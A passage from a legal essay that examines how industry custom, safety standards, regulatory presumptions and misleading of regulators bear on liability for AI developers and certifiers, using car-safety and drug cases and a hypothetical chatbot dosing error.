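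This is close to the argument for AI certificates, but Marchant proposes less protection than the AI bills do. A company could use its compliance with the standard as evidence of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could answer with other evidence. Plaintiffs could also use the standard against a company that ignored it. Ohio's bill would give developers much stronger protection, but it would not count the failure to seek verification against them. A developer that never sought it would face an ordinary negligence claim.

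Compliance with industry standards protects a company most against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Courts in Georgia generally regard them as improper when a company has followed the relevant regulations and industry standards, and a federal appeals court has reasoned that compliance tends to disprove a "conscious disregard" for safety. Courts have still allowed punitive damages against companies that met the standard but knew of a remaining danger and did not fix it or warn people. The woman's lawyers would argue that the 60 bad answers put the developer in that group.

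Marchant, who chairs a working group on a standard for governing AI within organisations, acknowledges several problems with standards. They may compete, and a company may adopt only the convenient ones. Industry experts dominate many of the committees that write them. Jurors may be unable to tell whether a company complied, and in 2025 nobody offered independent certification for the self-driving car standards. Competent AI certifiers could help jurors judge compliance.

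Courts also give less weight to a standard that a few companies put together than to one from an established body, and may exclude a standard that does not address the danger that caused the injury. In a case about drug doses, a court might keep the jury from seeing a certificate that covered only cyberattacks. One Wisconsin court upheld the exclusion of a ladder standard as evidence of custom because people from outside the industry had sat on the committee. Marchant calls that decision wrong-headed. Applied to AI, it would have the strange effect of counting certifiers' independence from the industry against their standards, even though supporters of certification want that independence.

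### What AI developers customarily do

By 2026 the largest AI developers have a recognisable set of safety practices. They test new models before release, often with red teams, and publish system cards. Many also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

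Developers can also follow two general standards published in 2023. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Hurwitz and Lu stress that ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, not any measurable safety property.

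The practices are fairly uniform in outline but vary much more in detail. Companies choose their own tests, set their own thresholds and decide how much to disclose. They also do not agree on when a system card is necessary. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) found no uniform set of performance measures and no mature market of insurers or certifiers, and described the adoption of AI standards as uneven.

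*Trimarco* requires a custom to be fairly well defined. Testing a major new model for dangerous capabilities before release probably meets that requirement among the largest developers, so a large developer that skipped those tests would have difficulty defending the omission. A custom about how many dosing errors are acceptable, or about connecting chatbots to drug databases, would be much harder to prove. The safety frameworks provide little evidence of one, because they mostly concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. In the woman's case, the developer did test its chatbot, but custom provides very little guidance on what it should have done with the result.

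California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made part of this custom law by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. At least in California, a developer can no longer present such a framework as proof that it goes further than others.

Lawsuits may make other practices common. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first thought them more of a toy than a tool. American courts began admitting X-ray pictures as evidence in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take them in every difficult case, if only to protect themselves, and X-rays became standard practice. If juries start asking AI developers for their tests on medical questions, developers may routinely run them for the same reason.

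### When a developer breaks its own rules

Suppose the developer had published a policy promising not to release any model that gave unsafe answers to more than 5 per cent of questions about medicines. Its own test found that the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 12 per cent, but the developer released it anyway. The developer had set the limit voluntarily, and no industry custom required it.

The broken promise would still be useful evidence. Courts generally treat a company's internal rules like outside standards, as relevant to reasonable care but not decisive. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Massachusetts decision, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.*, for the point that a company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk. The policy would show that the developer had thought about the danger and believed it could meet the limit. The developer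 would then have difficulty arguing that the precaution was unheard of or impossibly expensive.

A plaintiff might also claim that the policy itself created a legal duty, but that is harder to establish. Courts usually ask whether somebody relied on the promise or whether the company's conduct increased the danger, and an aspiration on a website is not enough. The woman had probably never read the policy. A federal court in Kansas rejected a similar argument against the seed company Syngenta, although the plaintiffs there had suffered financial losses rather than physical injuries.

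A company that advertises that its product meets a safety standard can face a claim for breach of warranty, as well as negligence, if the product doesn't meet it. In *Herrera v. Sherrill*, a federal court in Maryland allowed expert evidence that a company had promoted its product as meeting safety standards without testing whether it did. The court thought this evidence relevant to both claims. An AI developer that advertises its safety framework but ignores it runs a similar risk.

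If a company is liable every time it misses a target that its rivals never set, its lawyers will tell it to set lower targets or to write them so vaguely that nobody can break them. This is a good reason not to treat a breach of internal rules as negligence in itself. It is a weaker reason to keep the policy from the jury, which can consider that the target was unusually strict and how far the developer fell short of it.

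Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law, if the statute covers that framework. In California, that could raise a presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code, but only if the injury came from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, so it would probably not help a woman with liver failure prove negligence.

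Under Ohio's bill, a broken policy would matter most if the developer had shown it to its certifier, the IVO. Failing to keep to what it told the IVO is one of the six ways to rebut the presumption. Breaking a promise made only to the public is not on the list, so the plaintiff would have to prove that the breach was reckless or that it fell under another of the six.

### Custom and compliance in strict liability claims

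In a negligence case, nearly every court will let the jury hear evidence that the defendant followed custom or met a standard. Whether to admit that evidence is a harder question in strict liability cases over defective products, because the maker's care is not at issue.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a manufacturer cannot defend a product's design with evidence that it complied with government regulations or industry standards when the test is whether the product's risks outweigh its usefulness. The court reasoned that such evidence provides no information about the product itself and "diverts attention" to the manufacturer's conduct and the opinions of whoever wrote the standard.

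California takes a middle course. *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) concerned a pickup truck without electronic stability control, a system that helps prevent skids. The California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry custom can be admissible, depending on its purpose. Marchant reads the case as allowing a manufacturer to show that it acted reasonably. Hurwitz and Lu read it more narrowly. In their view, custom can help the jury judge whether another design was feasible and what it would have cost, but the manufacturer cannot use custom to argue that it was not negligent. The narrower reading fits better with strict liability.

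Hurwitz and Lu call this a split between jurisdictions, but the main decisions they cite for excluding the evidence all come from Pennsylvania. A defence lawyer whom Marchant quotes says Pennsylvania is the only state that stops defendants, but not plaintiffs, from relying on voluntary standards in design cases.

If courts treat chatbots as products, the split will affect how plaintiffs frame their claims. In Pennsylvania, the woman's lawyers might drop the negligence claim and sue only over the chatbot's design, to keep the certificate away from the jury. But the developer would then ask the judge to exclude evidence that it knew about the dosing errors and ignored them, because that evidence also concerns its conduct. In California, the jury might hear about the certificate in both claims, with an instruction to use it for different purposes in each.

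## Evidence that the certified standard was too weak

A product can meet a safety standard and still injure people because the standard was too weak. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff's lawyers can argue this to the jury. But some states presume by statute that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the government's standard. In Texas, a plaintiff may have to overcome that presumption by proving that the standard itself was inadequate, and a seat belt case shows how hard that can be.

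### When compliance becomes a presumption

At common law, a manufacturer that obeys a safety regulation can still be negligent, because the regulation is only a minimum. A regulator writes rules for a whole industry, cannot foresee every design, and may take decades to update them. In *Hyundai v. Alvarado* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court explained that a carmaker may choose to meet only the federal minimum and treat damages "as a cost of doing business".

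Texas changed this in 2003, after its legislature found that courts were holding manufacturers liable for products that met every applicable federal standard. Section 82.008 of the state's Civil Practice and Remedies Code presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for an injury caused by a product's design if it establishes three things:

- The design complied with mandatory federal safety standards.
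- Those standards applied to the product when it was made.
- They "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm".

The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing either that the standards were "inadequate to protect the public" against unreasonable dangers, or that the company withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgement of their adequacy. If she succeeds, compliance is again one piece of evidence among others.

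Justice Lehrmann, in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024), lists ten other states with presumptions similar to Texas's, including Indiana, whose statute helped Ford in *Schultz*. Of the ten, only Oklahoma and Kansas specify how to rebut the presumption. Oklahoma copied the Texas grounds. Kansas requires the plaintiff to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. This is close to what a plaintiff must already prove in a negligence case, whereas the Texas test also raises a question about the standard itself.

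### Whether the standard covered the risk

The third condition has defeated the presumption in several cases. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), a front airbag failed to inflate in a collision, allegedly because of faulty wiring connectors. The car met the federal standard, which required airbags and set crash tests for them. But those tests were designed for airbags that inflate, so the Texas Supreme Court held that the standard did not govern the risk that one wouldn't.

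The Fifth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied the same reasoning in *Kim v. American Honda*. In a side-impact crash, the driver of a 2014 Honda CR-V slid towards the passenger's side, and his head struck the front passenger's. Honda described the risk as "injury in a side-impact collision", which federal standards plainly address. The trial judge described it as injury to one occupant from the far side of the car during a near-side collision. Honda's representative agreed that no federal standard addressed that risk. The appeals court approved the narrower description and upheld the judgment against Honda.

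The outcome therefore depended on how the judge described the risk. In an earlier case about a tyre, the same court had preferred the broad term "tire failure" to the plaintiffs' more specific description of treads separating late in a tyre's life. An AI developer would want a broad term such as "medical errors", while the woman with liver failure would want a narrow one, such as the risk that a chatbot overlooks an ingredient found in two medicines.

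### The detachable seat belt

Shortly after midnight in November 2015, Sarah Milburn got into an Uber in Dallas with five friends. She sat in the middle of the third row of a 2011 Honda Odyssey, where the seat belt hung from the ceiling and had two buckles. Passengers were supposed to fasten only the buckle at the left hip. The one at the right hip was an anchor, which the owner could release with a key-like tool to retract the belt and fold the seat into the floor.

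That night the belt's anchor was unfastened. Milburn pulled the belt across her body and buckled it on the left, which left her lap unrestrained. A pickup truck hit the minivan and overturned it, and the shoulder belt caught her neck. Her five friends got out without help, but Milburn was left quadriplegic.

Milburn settled with the other defendants and went to trial against Honda. Her lawyers had run two studies in which they asked people to fasten an unanchored belt in the same seat of a 2011 Odyssey, and 50 of 53 did it incorrectly. Joellen Gill, an expert in how people use products, testified that this mistake was foreseeable. Steven Meyer, an engineer, said that Honda should have attached the whole belt to the seat. Honda's witnesses replied that the industry had used detachable belts for almost 20 years and that Honda knew of no other complaint or lawsuit about this one. Honda had not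 tested whether people could use the belt correctly, because it did not regard the technology as new.

The jury found that Honda had designed the minivan negligently. It also found that the design met the federal standard, and that the standard was inadequate to protect the public. It assigned 63 per cent of the responsibility to Honda, 32 per cent to the Uber driver and 5 per cent to Milburn, and put her losses at about $37 million. After deductions for her share and her settlements, the judge ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million. The Dallas Court of Appeals affirmed, calling the case a "battle of the experts" that the jury was entitled to resolve.

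In June 2024 the Texas Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two and ordered that Milburn receive nothing from Honda.

### What the majority wanted beyond a dangerous design

Lehrmann's majority opinion first held that the federal standard governed the risk. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, expressly allowed this kind of belt in this kind of seat in 2004, while acknowledging that people can misuse detachable belts. It considered requiring belts built into the seat, but noted their extra cost and the cargo space that owners might lose. It also banned push-button releases to keep people from detaching the anchor by accident.

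The majority then held that a defective design and an inadequate standard are separate questions, so Milburn had to rebut the presumption as well as prove a defect. If proof of a dangerous design were enough to rebut the presumption, a plaintiff who proved her ordinary case would rebut it automatically, and the statute would have no effect. Tanford saw this problem in Indiana's presumption. The Texas Trial Lawyers Association had argued for something like automatic rebuttal. According to TCJL's *SCOTX Sets Nuclear Verdict Product Liability Case for Oral Argument* (2023), the association's brief relied on Thayer's theory of presumptions.

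According to the majority, Milburn might have shown that the standard was inadequate with evidence that NHTSA had ignored the possibility of misuse or had looked only at cost. She could also have argued that the agency considered everything and "got it wrong", but she would have needed much more evidence about the considerations it had to balance. Lehrmann gave the example that few people sit in a rear centre seat, which reduces the benefit of any rule about it. Neither of Milburn's experts had discussed this, and Gill had not read the standards. Without "a comprehensive review of the various factors and tradeoffs", neither a court nor a jury could generally call a standard inadequate.

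The majority also recognized that a sound standard could later become inadequate. A plaintiff could point to "a material change in technology" or to new studies and data about injuries. Milburn had no such evidence, since nobody had reported a similar injury. Gill replied at trial that many people may have worn the belt wrongly without ever being in a crash. The majority accepted this but asked how it would have changed NHTSA's analysis.

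### A political judgement or a conclusive presumption

In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, Justice Blacklock joined the majority but understood the jury's task differently. He argued that nobody can judge whether a regulation is adequate without relying on their own values. One juror might be content with the unregulated cars of earlier decades, which were more dangerous but cheaper and simpler, while another might want a car that won't move until every passenger is properly belted. In his view, a court could not call either juror wrong without making a political judgement of its own, so a jury's disagreement with the agency should be "essentially unreviewable".

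Blacklock nevertheless voted for Honda because the jurors had not heard enough to make that judgement. Milburn's experts had encouraged them to condemn the standard on safety alone. Blacklock thought a qualified regulatory expert had to explain what NHTSA was balancing besides safety. The majority said only that such a witness would be "integral in most cases".

Devine dissented in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, arguing that the test under the statute is whether the standard was inadequate, and that the statute contains nothing about how the agency reached it. Regulators could consider everything they should and still set a standard that fails to protect people. Devine also disputed that the statute would be pointless without the majority's extra requirements. Jurors would still have to answer two questions, one about the product and its user and another about the standard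 and the public as a whole, and their answers would often differ.

Devine pointed out that the jury had heard a good deal about NHTSA's reasoning, because Honda's lawyers had Meyer read parts of it aloud. The jury heard, for example, that a detachable system cost about $32 and a belt built into the seat about $47, and that the key-like tool was meant to stop people from wearing only the lap belt, a different mistake from Milburn's. NHTSA's published reasons do not discuss passengers who wear only the shoulder belt, which weakens the majority's claim that the agency had weighed the risk.

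Devine's most serious charge in dissent was that the majority had made a rebuttable presumption "conclusive". He thought the required review was "nigh impossible", and took the majority's refusal to order a new trial as a sign that they knew it. The court was interpreting this part of the statute for the first time, so Milburn's lawyers could not have known what evidence it would require.

The majority was right that a plaintiff should have to prove something about the standard as well as the product, but that does not mean she must reconstruct the agency's reasoning. If a standard permits a design that 50 of 53 people use wrongly, and more than 800,000 minivans have that design, a jury has some basis for doubting the standard. The refusal of a new trial is even harder to defend.

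TCJL (2024), a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits and filed a brief supporting Honda, still thought that the majority had given future plaintiffs "something of a roadmap". It also warned manufacturers not to become complacent about outdated standards. Two cases about car seats show how far plaintiffs can get with that approach.

### A standard that a lawn chair can pass

Ben and Kristi Reavis were stopped in traffic in Dallas when an SUV hit their 2002 Lexus from behind at more than 45 miles an hour. Their seatbacks bent backwards, both parents slid up them, and their heads struck their two children in the back seat. The parents had minor injuries, but the children, aged five and three, suffered fractured skulls and brain damage. A jury assessed actual damages at more than $98 million and added punitive damages.

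Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, relied on the presumption, but the Dallas Court of Appeals held in *Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc. v. Reavis* (Nowell, 2021) that the family had rebutted it. The federal standard required seatbacks to have a strength of 3,300 inch-pounds and had not changed significantly since 1967. The family's expert showed the jury videos of a lawn chair and a banquet chair passing the test. All carmakers greatly exceeded the standard, and Toyota had exceeded it by over 600 per cent in this model. Toyota's own expert agreed that the 3,300 inch-pound requirement, taken in isolation, had proved inadequate to protect the public.

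That concession was probably the strongest evidence, because it concerned the standard directly and came from the opposing side. The lawn chair evidence was nearly as strong, because it showed that the test did not distinguish car seats from garden furniture. The 600 per cent figure is weaker evidence. Nowell inferred from it that carmakers considered the standard insufficient, but a company may exceed a minimum for comfort or durability.

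Toyota also argued that the family had to discredit every applicable standard, including those for seat belts. Nowell rejected this because a single adequate standard would then make the presumption impossible to rebut. The court found a second ground for rebuttal in Toyota's response to two senators who had asked about seatbacks.

*Reavis* came three years before the Texas Supreme Court decided *Milburn*, and only part of its reasoning is consistent with the later case. Nowell relied partly on evidence that Toyota's seats and belts had failed although they met the standards. Lehrmann rejected that inference from a bad product to a bad standard. The family might also have needed to answer an argument that a carmakers' trade association had made to the senators, that stronger seats could cause other injuries. But the concession, the lawn chair and the growing strength of modern seats all suggest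 that the standard was out of date by 2002, which is a kind of argument *Milburn* expressly leaves open.

### *Shaffer v. Toyota*

A federal judge in Oklahoma reached the opposite result on the same seatback standard. In January 2020, 15-year-old Hope Shaffer was in the back of a new Toyota Corolla during a driving lesson when a truck hit it. Her parents allege that the instructor's seat gave way and his head struck hers, killing her. Toyota says she hit a rigid object inside the car.

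Judge David Russell's orders are attached to Gupta Wessler's *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025), which the family's lawyers filed on appeal. Oklahoma's Supreme Court had never interpreted the statute, so Russell had to predict how it would do so. He expected it to follow *Milburn*, and he ruled for Toyota in February 2025 without a trial.

The Shaffers had evidence that Milburn lacked. In 1998 NHTSA acknowledged that the standard "requires inadequate seat strength" for severe rear impacts and that better technology had become available. The family also had reports of earlier injuries. Russell replied that the standard has to protect people of many sizes in many kinds of crash. In his view, evidence that a seat was too weak for severe rear impacts did not prove that the standard was inadequate for the public as a whole, and neither did the standard's age. He wanted evidence that NHTSA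 had made a mistake when it weighed these considerations and decided against a change.

The family had also sued for negligence, arguing that this claim concerned Toyota's conduct, including its poor testing and its knowledge of the danger. In June 2025 Russell held that the presumption covered this claim too, because a defective seat was still the alleged cause of death. So under a presumption against liability, proof that a company knew of a danger may not help the plaintiff unless it also fits one of the grounds of rebuttal.

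The appeal depends largely on what NHTSA did in 2004, when it abandoned a plan to strengthen the standard. Toyota argues that the agency found no need for a change. Gupta Wessler's *Reply Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026) counters that NHTSA had said it lacked the data for "an informed decision" on a new rule. If so, the agency made no considered judgement for a court to respect. The brief adds that, under *Milburn*, later developments are a separate way to rebut the presumption and don't require the plaintiff to show that the agency made a mistake.

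The Shaffers have the better reading of *Milburn* on that last point. Lehrmann wrote that later developments might count even without evidence that the standard was inadequate when the agency adopted it. It is less clear that their evidence proves inadequacy, because NHTSA was unsure whether stronger seats would help some passengers and harm others. But the Shaffers only had to show that a reasonable jury could agree with them, and the agency's criticism of its own standard seems enough. The appeal was still pending in the Tenth Circuit when the family's lawyers filed their reply in April 2026. If Russell's ruling stands, Devine's charge that the presumption is conclusive will look much stronger.

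### Whether a certifier deserves the same deference

Section 82.008 applies only to mandatory standards that the federal government has adopted, so a voluntary certificate from a private body would not trigger it. But a court interpreting a new AI statute might borrow the section's reasoning. *Milburn* is based on the idea that manufacturers may rely on an agency's "cogent determination" that a design's risks are reasonable. An AI certifier might claim the same respect for its determinations.

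Blacklock's concurrence provides part of the case for agreeing. Every safety standard involves trade-offs, whoever writes it. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines would never give a wrong dose, but some people would then guess the dose themselves. A certifier that allows a few errors may have decided that such guessing is more dangerous. Jurors who hear only about one woman's liver failure would judge that decision on safety alone, which is what Blacklock objected to in *Milburn*. Developers also need to know in advance what they have to build. And under Ohio's bill, the certifier would need a state licence and a plan with measurable targets, which would give its standard some public authority.

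The opposing argument starts with how NHTSA makes its rules. Congress authorized the agency to set standards that bind every carmaker. The agency publishes its proposals, takes public comment, and publicly explains its final choice. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The *Milburn* majority borrowed from that body of law when it described what might show that a standard was inadequate. A private certifier need not follow such procedures unless a statute requires it, and the developer chooses and pays the certifier.

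The lack of a public record matters most. Lehrmann could point to NHTSA's "thorough documentation" of its decision. If a certifier wrote down no reasons, even a plaintiff with good experts could not review the factors and trade-offs it considered. Applying *Milburn* strictly would then give a certifier's standard the most protection when nobody could tell whether it was well considered.

There is even less reason to defer to an AI test suite (a collection of evaluations) than to a certifier. Its designers may have built it to compare models for research, without asking how many failures the public should tolerate. That question arises only when somebody sets a pass mark, and that person may know little about medicine.

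The better rule would make deference to a standard depend on the certifier's record of its reasoning. If the certifier published its reasons, considered the risk in question and invited outside criticism, the plaintiff can fairly be expected to address those reasons. Otherwise, the jury should be free to judge the standard by what it allowed. Legislators could encourage good records by denying the presumption to any certificate based on a standard that lacks a written explanation. Minnesota's bill would partly serve this purpose by requiring certifiers to keep their assessment documents for ten years.

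### Showing that an AI standard was too weak

Ohio's AI bill has no equivalent of the Texas ground for inadequate standards. If the certifier's standard was badly inadequate but the developer met it honestly, the woman with liver failure would have to show that the developer was reckless to rely on it. Under Minnesota's bill, a weak standard would probably count as ordinary evidence against the presumption. In California, it would affect how much weight the jury gave the audit. If a legislature adopted the Texas test for AI certificates, her lawyers should look for three kinds of evidence.

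The first is a risk that the standard left out. Suppose the certifier asked the chatbot 300 questions about medicines, but each concerned a single drug. Her lawyers would first argue, as in *Kim*, that the standard did not govern the risk of doubling an ingredient, so the presumption never arose. This is their best argument because the developer would have to show that the standard covered the risk. If the judge defined the risk broadly enough for the standard to cover it, her lawyers could use the same gap to argue that the standard was inadequate. In *Oklahoma Farm Bureau v. Omega Flex* (2024), another federal judge in Oklahoma refused to end a case before trial because there was evidence that the regulator had not considered what lightning might do to the product. The judge called that evidence "minimally sufficient".

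Her lawyers could also attack a pass mark that had no support. Suppose the pass mark was 85 per cent and the developer's chatbot scored 88. Under *Milburn*, a doctor's testimony that 85 is too low would not be enough. The lawyers would need to find out how the certifier chose the figure. If its files showed that it picked 85 because all its customers could reach it, the certifier would resemble a regulator that considered only cost. The pass mark would be much harder to attack if the certifier had asked pharmacists how often they make similar mistakes and had estimated how many people would go without advice under a stricter rule.

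Third, the certifier or others in the field may already have known that the test was out of date. Russell's ruling suggests that the test's age alone will not prove this. Better evidence would be studies of injuries that the test failed to predict, or a certifier's admission that it was working on a replacement. Developers might also have trained their models on the test questions after these became public, so that high scores no longer meant good answers. The lawyers could repeat the lawn chair experiment by giving the test to an old model that everyone agrees is unsafe for medical advice. If the model passed, jurors could see that the test was too weak without the help of a regulatory expert.

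An AI statute should state whether the certified standard has to be adequate at release, at the latest update or on the day of the injury. Texas courts ask whether a standard was adequate when the manufacturer made the product, which is a fixed date for a minivan. A developer may change a chatbot every few weeks and leave it online for years, so a test that was adequate at release may be obsolete by the day the chatbot injures someone. Requiring the standard to be adequate on the day of the injury would give developers and certifiers the strongest reason to keep their tests current.

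## Evidence that the certifier was misled or tested something else

A plaintiff who accepts that the certifier's standard was adequate can still attack the certificate. The developer may have misled the certifier or kept quiet about a problem. The certifier may have tested a version or use of the model other than the one at issue, or lacked the independence or skill to do the work. American courts have dealt with misled regulators mostly in cases about drugs and medical devices.

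### Michigan's shield for approved drugs

In 1995 Michigan gave drug makers stronger protection than Ohio's AI bill would give developers. A maker was not liable for an injury if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug as safe and effective, and the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the maker's control. Justice Taylor (2003) called this an "absolute defense" in *Taylor v SmithKline Beecham Corporation*.

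The statute had an exception for bribing FDA officials and another for misleading the agency. To use the second, a patient had to show three things:

- The company intentionally withheld or misrepresented information about the drug.
- Federal law required the company to submit that information.
- With accurate information, the FDA would have refused approval or withdrawn it.

Michigan repealed the shield, effective 13 February 2024. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024) records testimony that intentional misrepresentation was hard to prove. Michigan residents had also missed out on settlements that patients elsewhere received, including one over Risperdal, an antipsychotic that allegedly caused men to grow breasts. Opponents of the repeal wanted to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption. According to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma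 Immunity Provision*, the repeal left a rebuttable presumption of non-liability in place.

### Lying to a federal agency

For most of the time the shield was in force, it was unclear whether patients could use the exception for misleading the FDA. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law that conflicts with it, and in 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court applied that principle to claims of fraud on the FDA.

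*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, which FindLaw reproduces, concerned bone screws made by AcroMed. The company twice asked the FDA to clear them for spinal surgery, and the FDA refused both times. With help from a consultancy called Buckman, AcroMed then split the device into parts, renamed them and applied to sell them for use in arms and legs. The FDA agreed in February 1986. Surgeons put the screws in patients' spines, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many plaintiffs alleged that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the screws would not otherwise have reached the market.

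The Court held that federal law pre-empted these claims. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and needs discretion in using them. If state juries could also judge what companies had told the agency, companies might protect themselves by sending it "a deluge of information" that it did not want.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The FDA knew about the fraud allegations and had left the screws on the market, so the plaintiffs could not prove that honest applications would have failed. Stevens would have allowed a claim if the agency had found fraud and removed the product.

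Michigan's exception restored patients' ordinary injury claims if the company had misled the FDA, whereas the plaintiffs in *Buckman* sued for the fraud on the agency itself. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, thought this difference immaterial. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), it held that federal law pre-empted the exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud.

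The Second Circuit disagreed two years later in a case about Rezulin, a diabetes drug that its makers withdrew after reports of liver damage. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert & Co*, Judge Calabresi (2006) pointed out that states have traditionally regulated health and safety, and that the patients were relying on ordinary duties that drug makers already owed them. Proof of fraud served only to rebut the company's defence. The Supreme Court took the case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* backed the drug maker. But the justices split four to four in 2008, which left the Second Circuit's ruling in place without settling the question for other courts.

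The Fifth Circuit agreed with *Garcia* in *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2012), a case about a man who died of a rare skin disease after taking Motrin. Texas presumes that a drug maker is not liable for inadequate warnings if the FDA approved them, unless the company withheld or misrepresented material information. Chief Judge Jones saw no real difference between suing over fraud on the FDA and using that fraud to rebut the presumption. Either way, a jury would have to decide what the company should have told the agency. The FDA had already rejected a claim that ibuprofen makers hid safety data, saying it had no evidence that they did.

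The same problem arose in *Marsh v. Genentech*, where the plaintiff alleged that the company had not sent the FDA updated safety information after its drug went on sale. The Sixth Circuit held that federal law pre-empted this argument too. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Widening a Circuit Split the Sixth Circuit Expands Preemption*, the court called such a failure "arguably a species of fraud on the agency".

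Jones was right that jurors would have to second-guess the FDA. But the result in Michigan was perverse, because the legislature had offered protection only to companies that dealt honestly with the agency, and *Garcia* kept the protection while removing most of that condition. *Desiano* is more faithful to the terms the legislature set.

### Why a state-licensed certifier is different

Pre-emption would matter much less for an AI certificate under a law like Ohio's. *Buckman* rests on the premise that the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates is "inherently federal". An Ohio IVO would get its licence from the state attorney general, and a developer's duties to it would come from the state's statute and the IVO's own rules, so a jury that decided whether a developer had misled the IVO would not interfere with any federal agency's work.

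That could change if Congress created its own certification scheme. If the FRONTIER Act passed and a state gave legal weight to assessments under it, a developer accused of misleading its assessor would probably cite *Buckman*. A state could reduce the risk of preemption by basing its presumption only on disclosures that state law requires.

Private certifiers raise another constitutional question, which Taylor discussed at length. The plaintiffs, who had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen, did not allege fraud but argued that Michigan had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to the FDA. The court disagreed because the FDA judged drugs for its own reasons, and Michigan had only attached a legal consequence to its findings, as a legislature does when it makes a rule depend on the time of day. A plaintiff could argue that a private AI certificate lacks this independent purpose because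 it might exist mainly to earn the benefit a statute gives it. The state's approval of each certifier's plan would help rebut that argument.

Rehnquist's practical worry also applies to private certifiers. If a developer could lose its protection over any omission, it might send the certifier every test log it had, and the certifier could miss the 60 bad answers about medicines among millions of harmless ones. A certifier can reduce this risk by specifying which results it wants and requiring a summary of the worst failures.

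### Whether silence has to be deliberate

Statutes differ on what a plaintiff must prove about a missing fact.

| | Michigan's drug shield, now repealed | Texas's presumption for drug warnings | Ohio's AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have acted deliberately? | Yes | The clause does not mention intent | Not for omissions or failures to disclose |
| Must the truth have changed the decision? | Yes | No, but the information must be required and material | Only if the plaintiff argues that an omission induced the certificate |
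| Must the missing fact be linked to the injury? | Not separately | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the developer of the chatbot that gave the woman the wrong dose never showed the certifier its test of 500 dosing questions. One team ran the test, and another team that knew nothing about it filled in the certifier's forms. Under Michigan's rule, the woman would probably fail because nobody hid anything on purpose. Under Ohio's bill, she could argue that the developer had failed to disclose a known shortcoming in its safeguards. The developer might reply that the shortcoming was not "known" because the team that filled in the forms had never heard of it.

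An omission should count, even if unintentional, when the developer had the information and a careful developer would have passed it on. Requiring intent would make sense if the exception existed only to punish dishonesty, but a court also needs to know how far it can trust the certificate. An innocent omission weakens a certificate as much as a lie does, because the certifier did not consider the 60 bad answers in either case. A company can also organise itself so that the people who deal with certifiers never learn bad news.

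A harder question is whether the missing fact must have changed the outcome. If the certifier's pass mark was 85 per cent, the developer could say that its internal score of 88 would have passed anyway. But a certifier that saw the full results might have granted the certificate on condition that the developer add a warning or link the chatbot to a drug database. Under Michigan's rule, the missing fact mattered only if the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval. That leaves out cases where a regulator would have allowed the product with changes, which is a common response to bad news. The FDA authorised changes to Rezulin's label four times before the drug left the market.

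A plaintiff would also have trouble proving what a certifier would have done if it had known about the omitted test. The certifier's staff are the obvious witnesses, but they may want to keep the developer as a client, or to blame it for a certificate that now embarrasses them. Under Stevens's approach in *Buckman*, the certifier's own actions would be better evidence. If it withdrew the certificate when it learned about the test, the omission probably mattered. The omission probably didn't matter if the certifier had the full results for months and did nothing, unless it was protecting its client.

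A fairer test would ask whether a careful certifier would have wanted the information before deciding whether to issue the certificate and on what conditions. If so, the developer could still try to show that disclosure would have made no difference. It is better placed to do this than the injured person, because it knows the certifier's requirements and has the correspondence between them.

Lawyers may also argue about whether a company can "withhold" something that nobody requested. In the Oklahoma case about Hope Shaffer's death, two senators had asked Toyota in 2016 for complaints, test results and seat strengths. Toyota had such information but replied with a two-page letter about its "robust safety culture". In a brief for Shaffer's parents, the law firm Gupta Wessler argues that this was withholding in the ordinary sense, since the senators asked for information and did not get it.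 Judge Russell held that this did not count as withholding, because two senators have no authority to set or change the seatback standard.

An AI statute should not depend on the word "withheld" alone. If the certifier never asked about drug interactions, a developer could stay silent about them and claim it had withheld nothing. Ohio's bill largely avoids this problem by including a separate duty to disclose. Developers owe that duty only to the certifier, so a misleading reply to a senator would not by itself be enough to overcome the presumption.

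### A certificate for a different version

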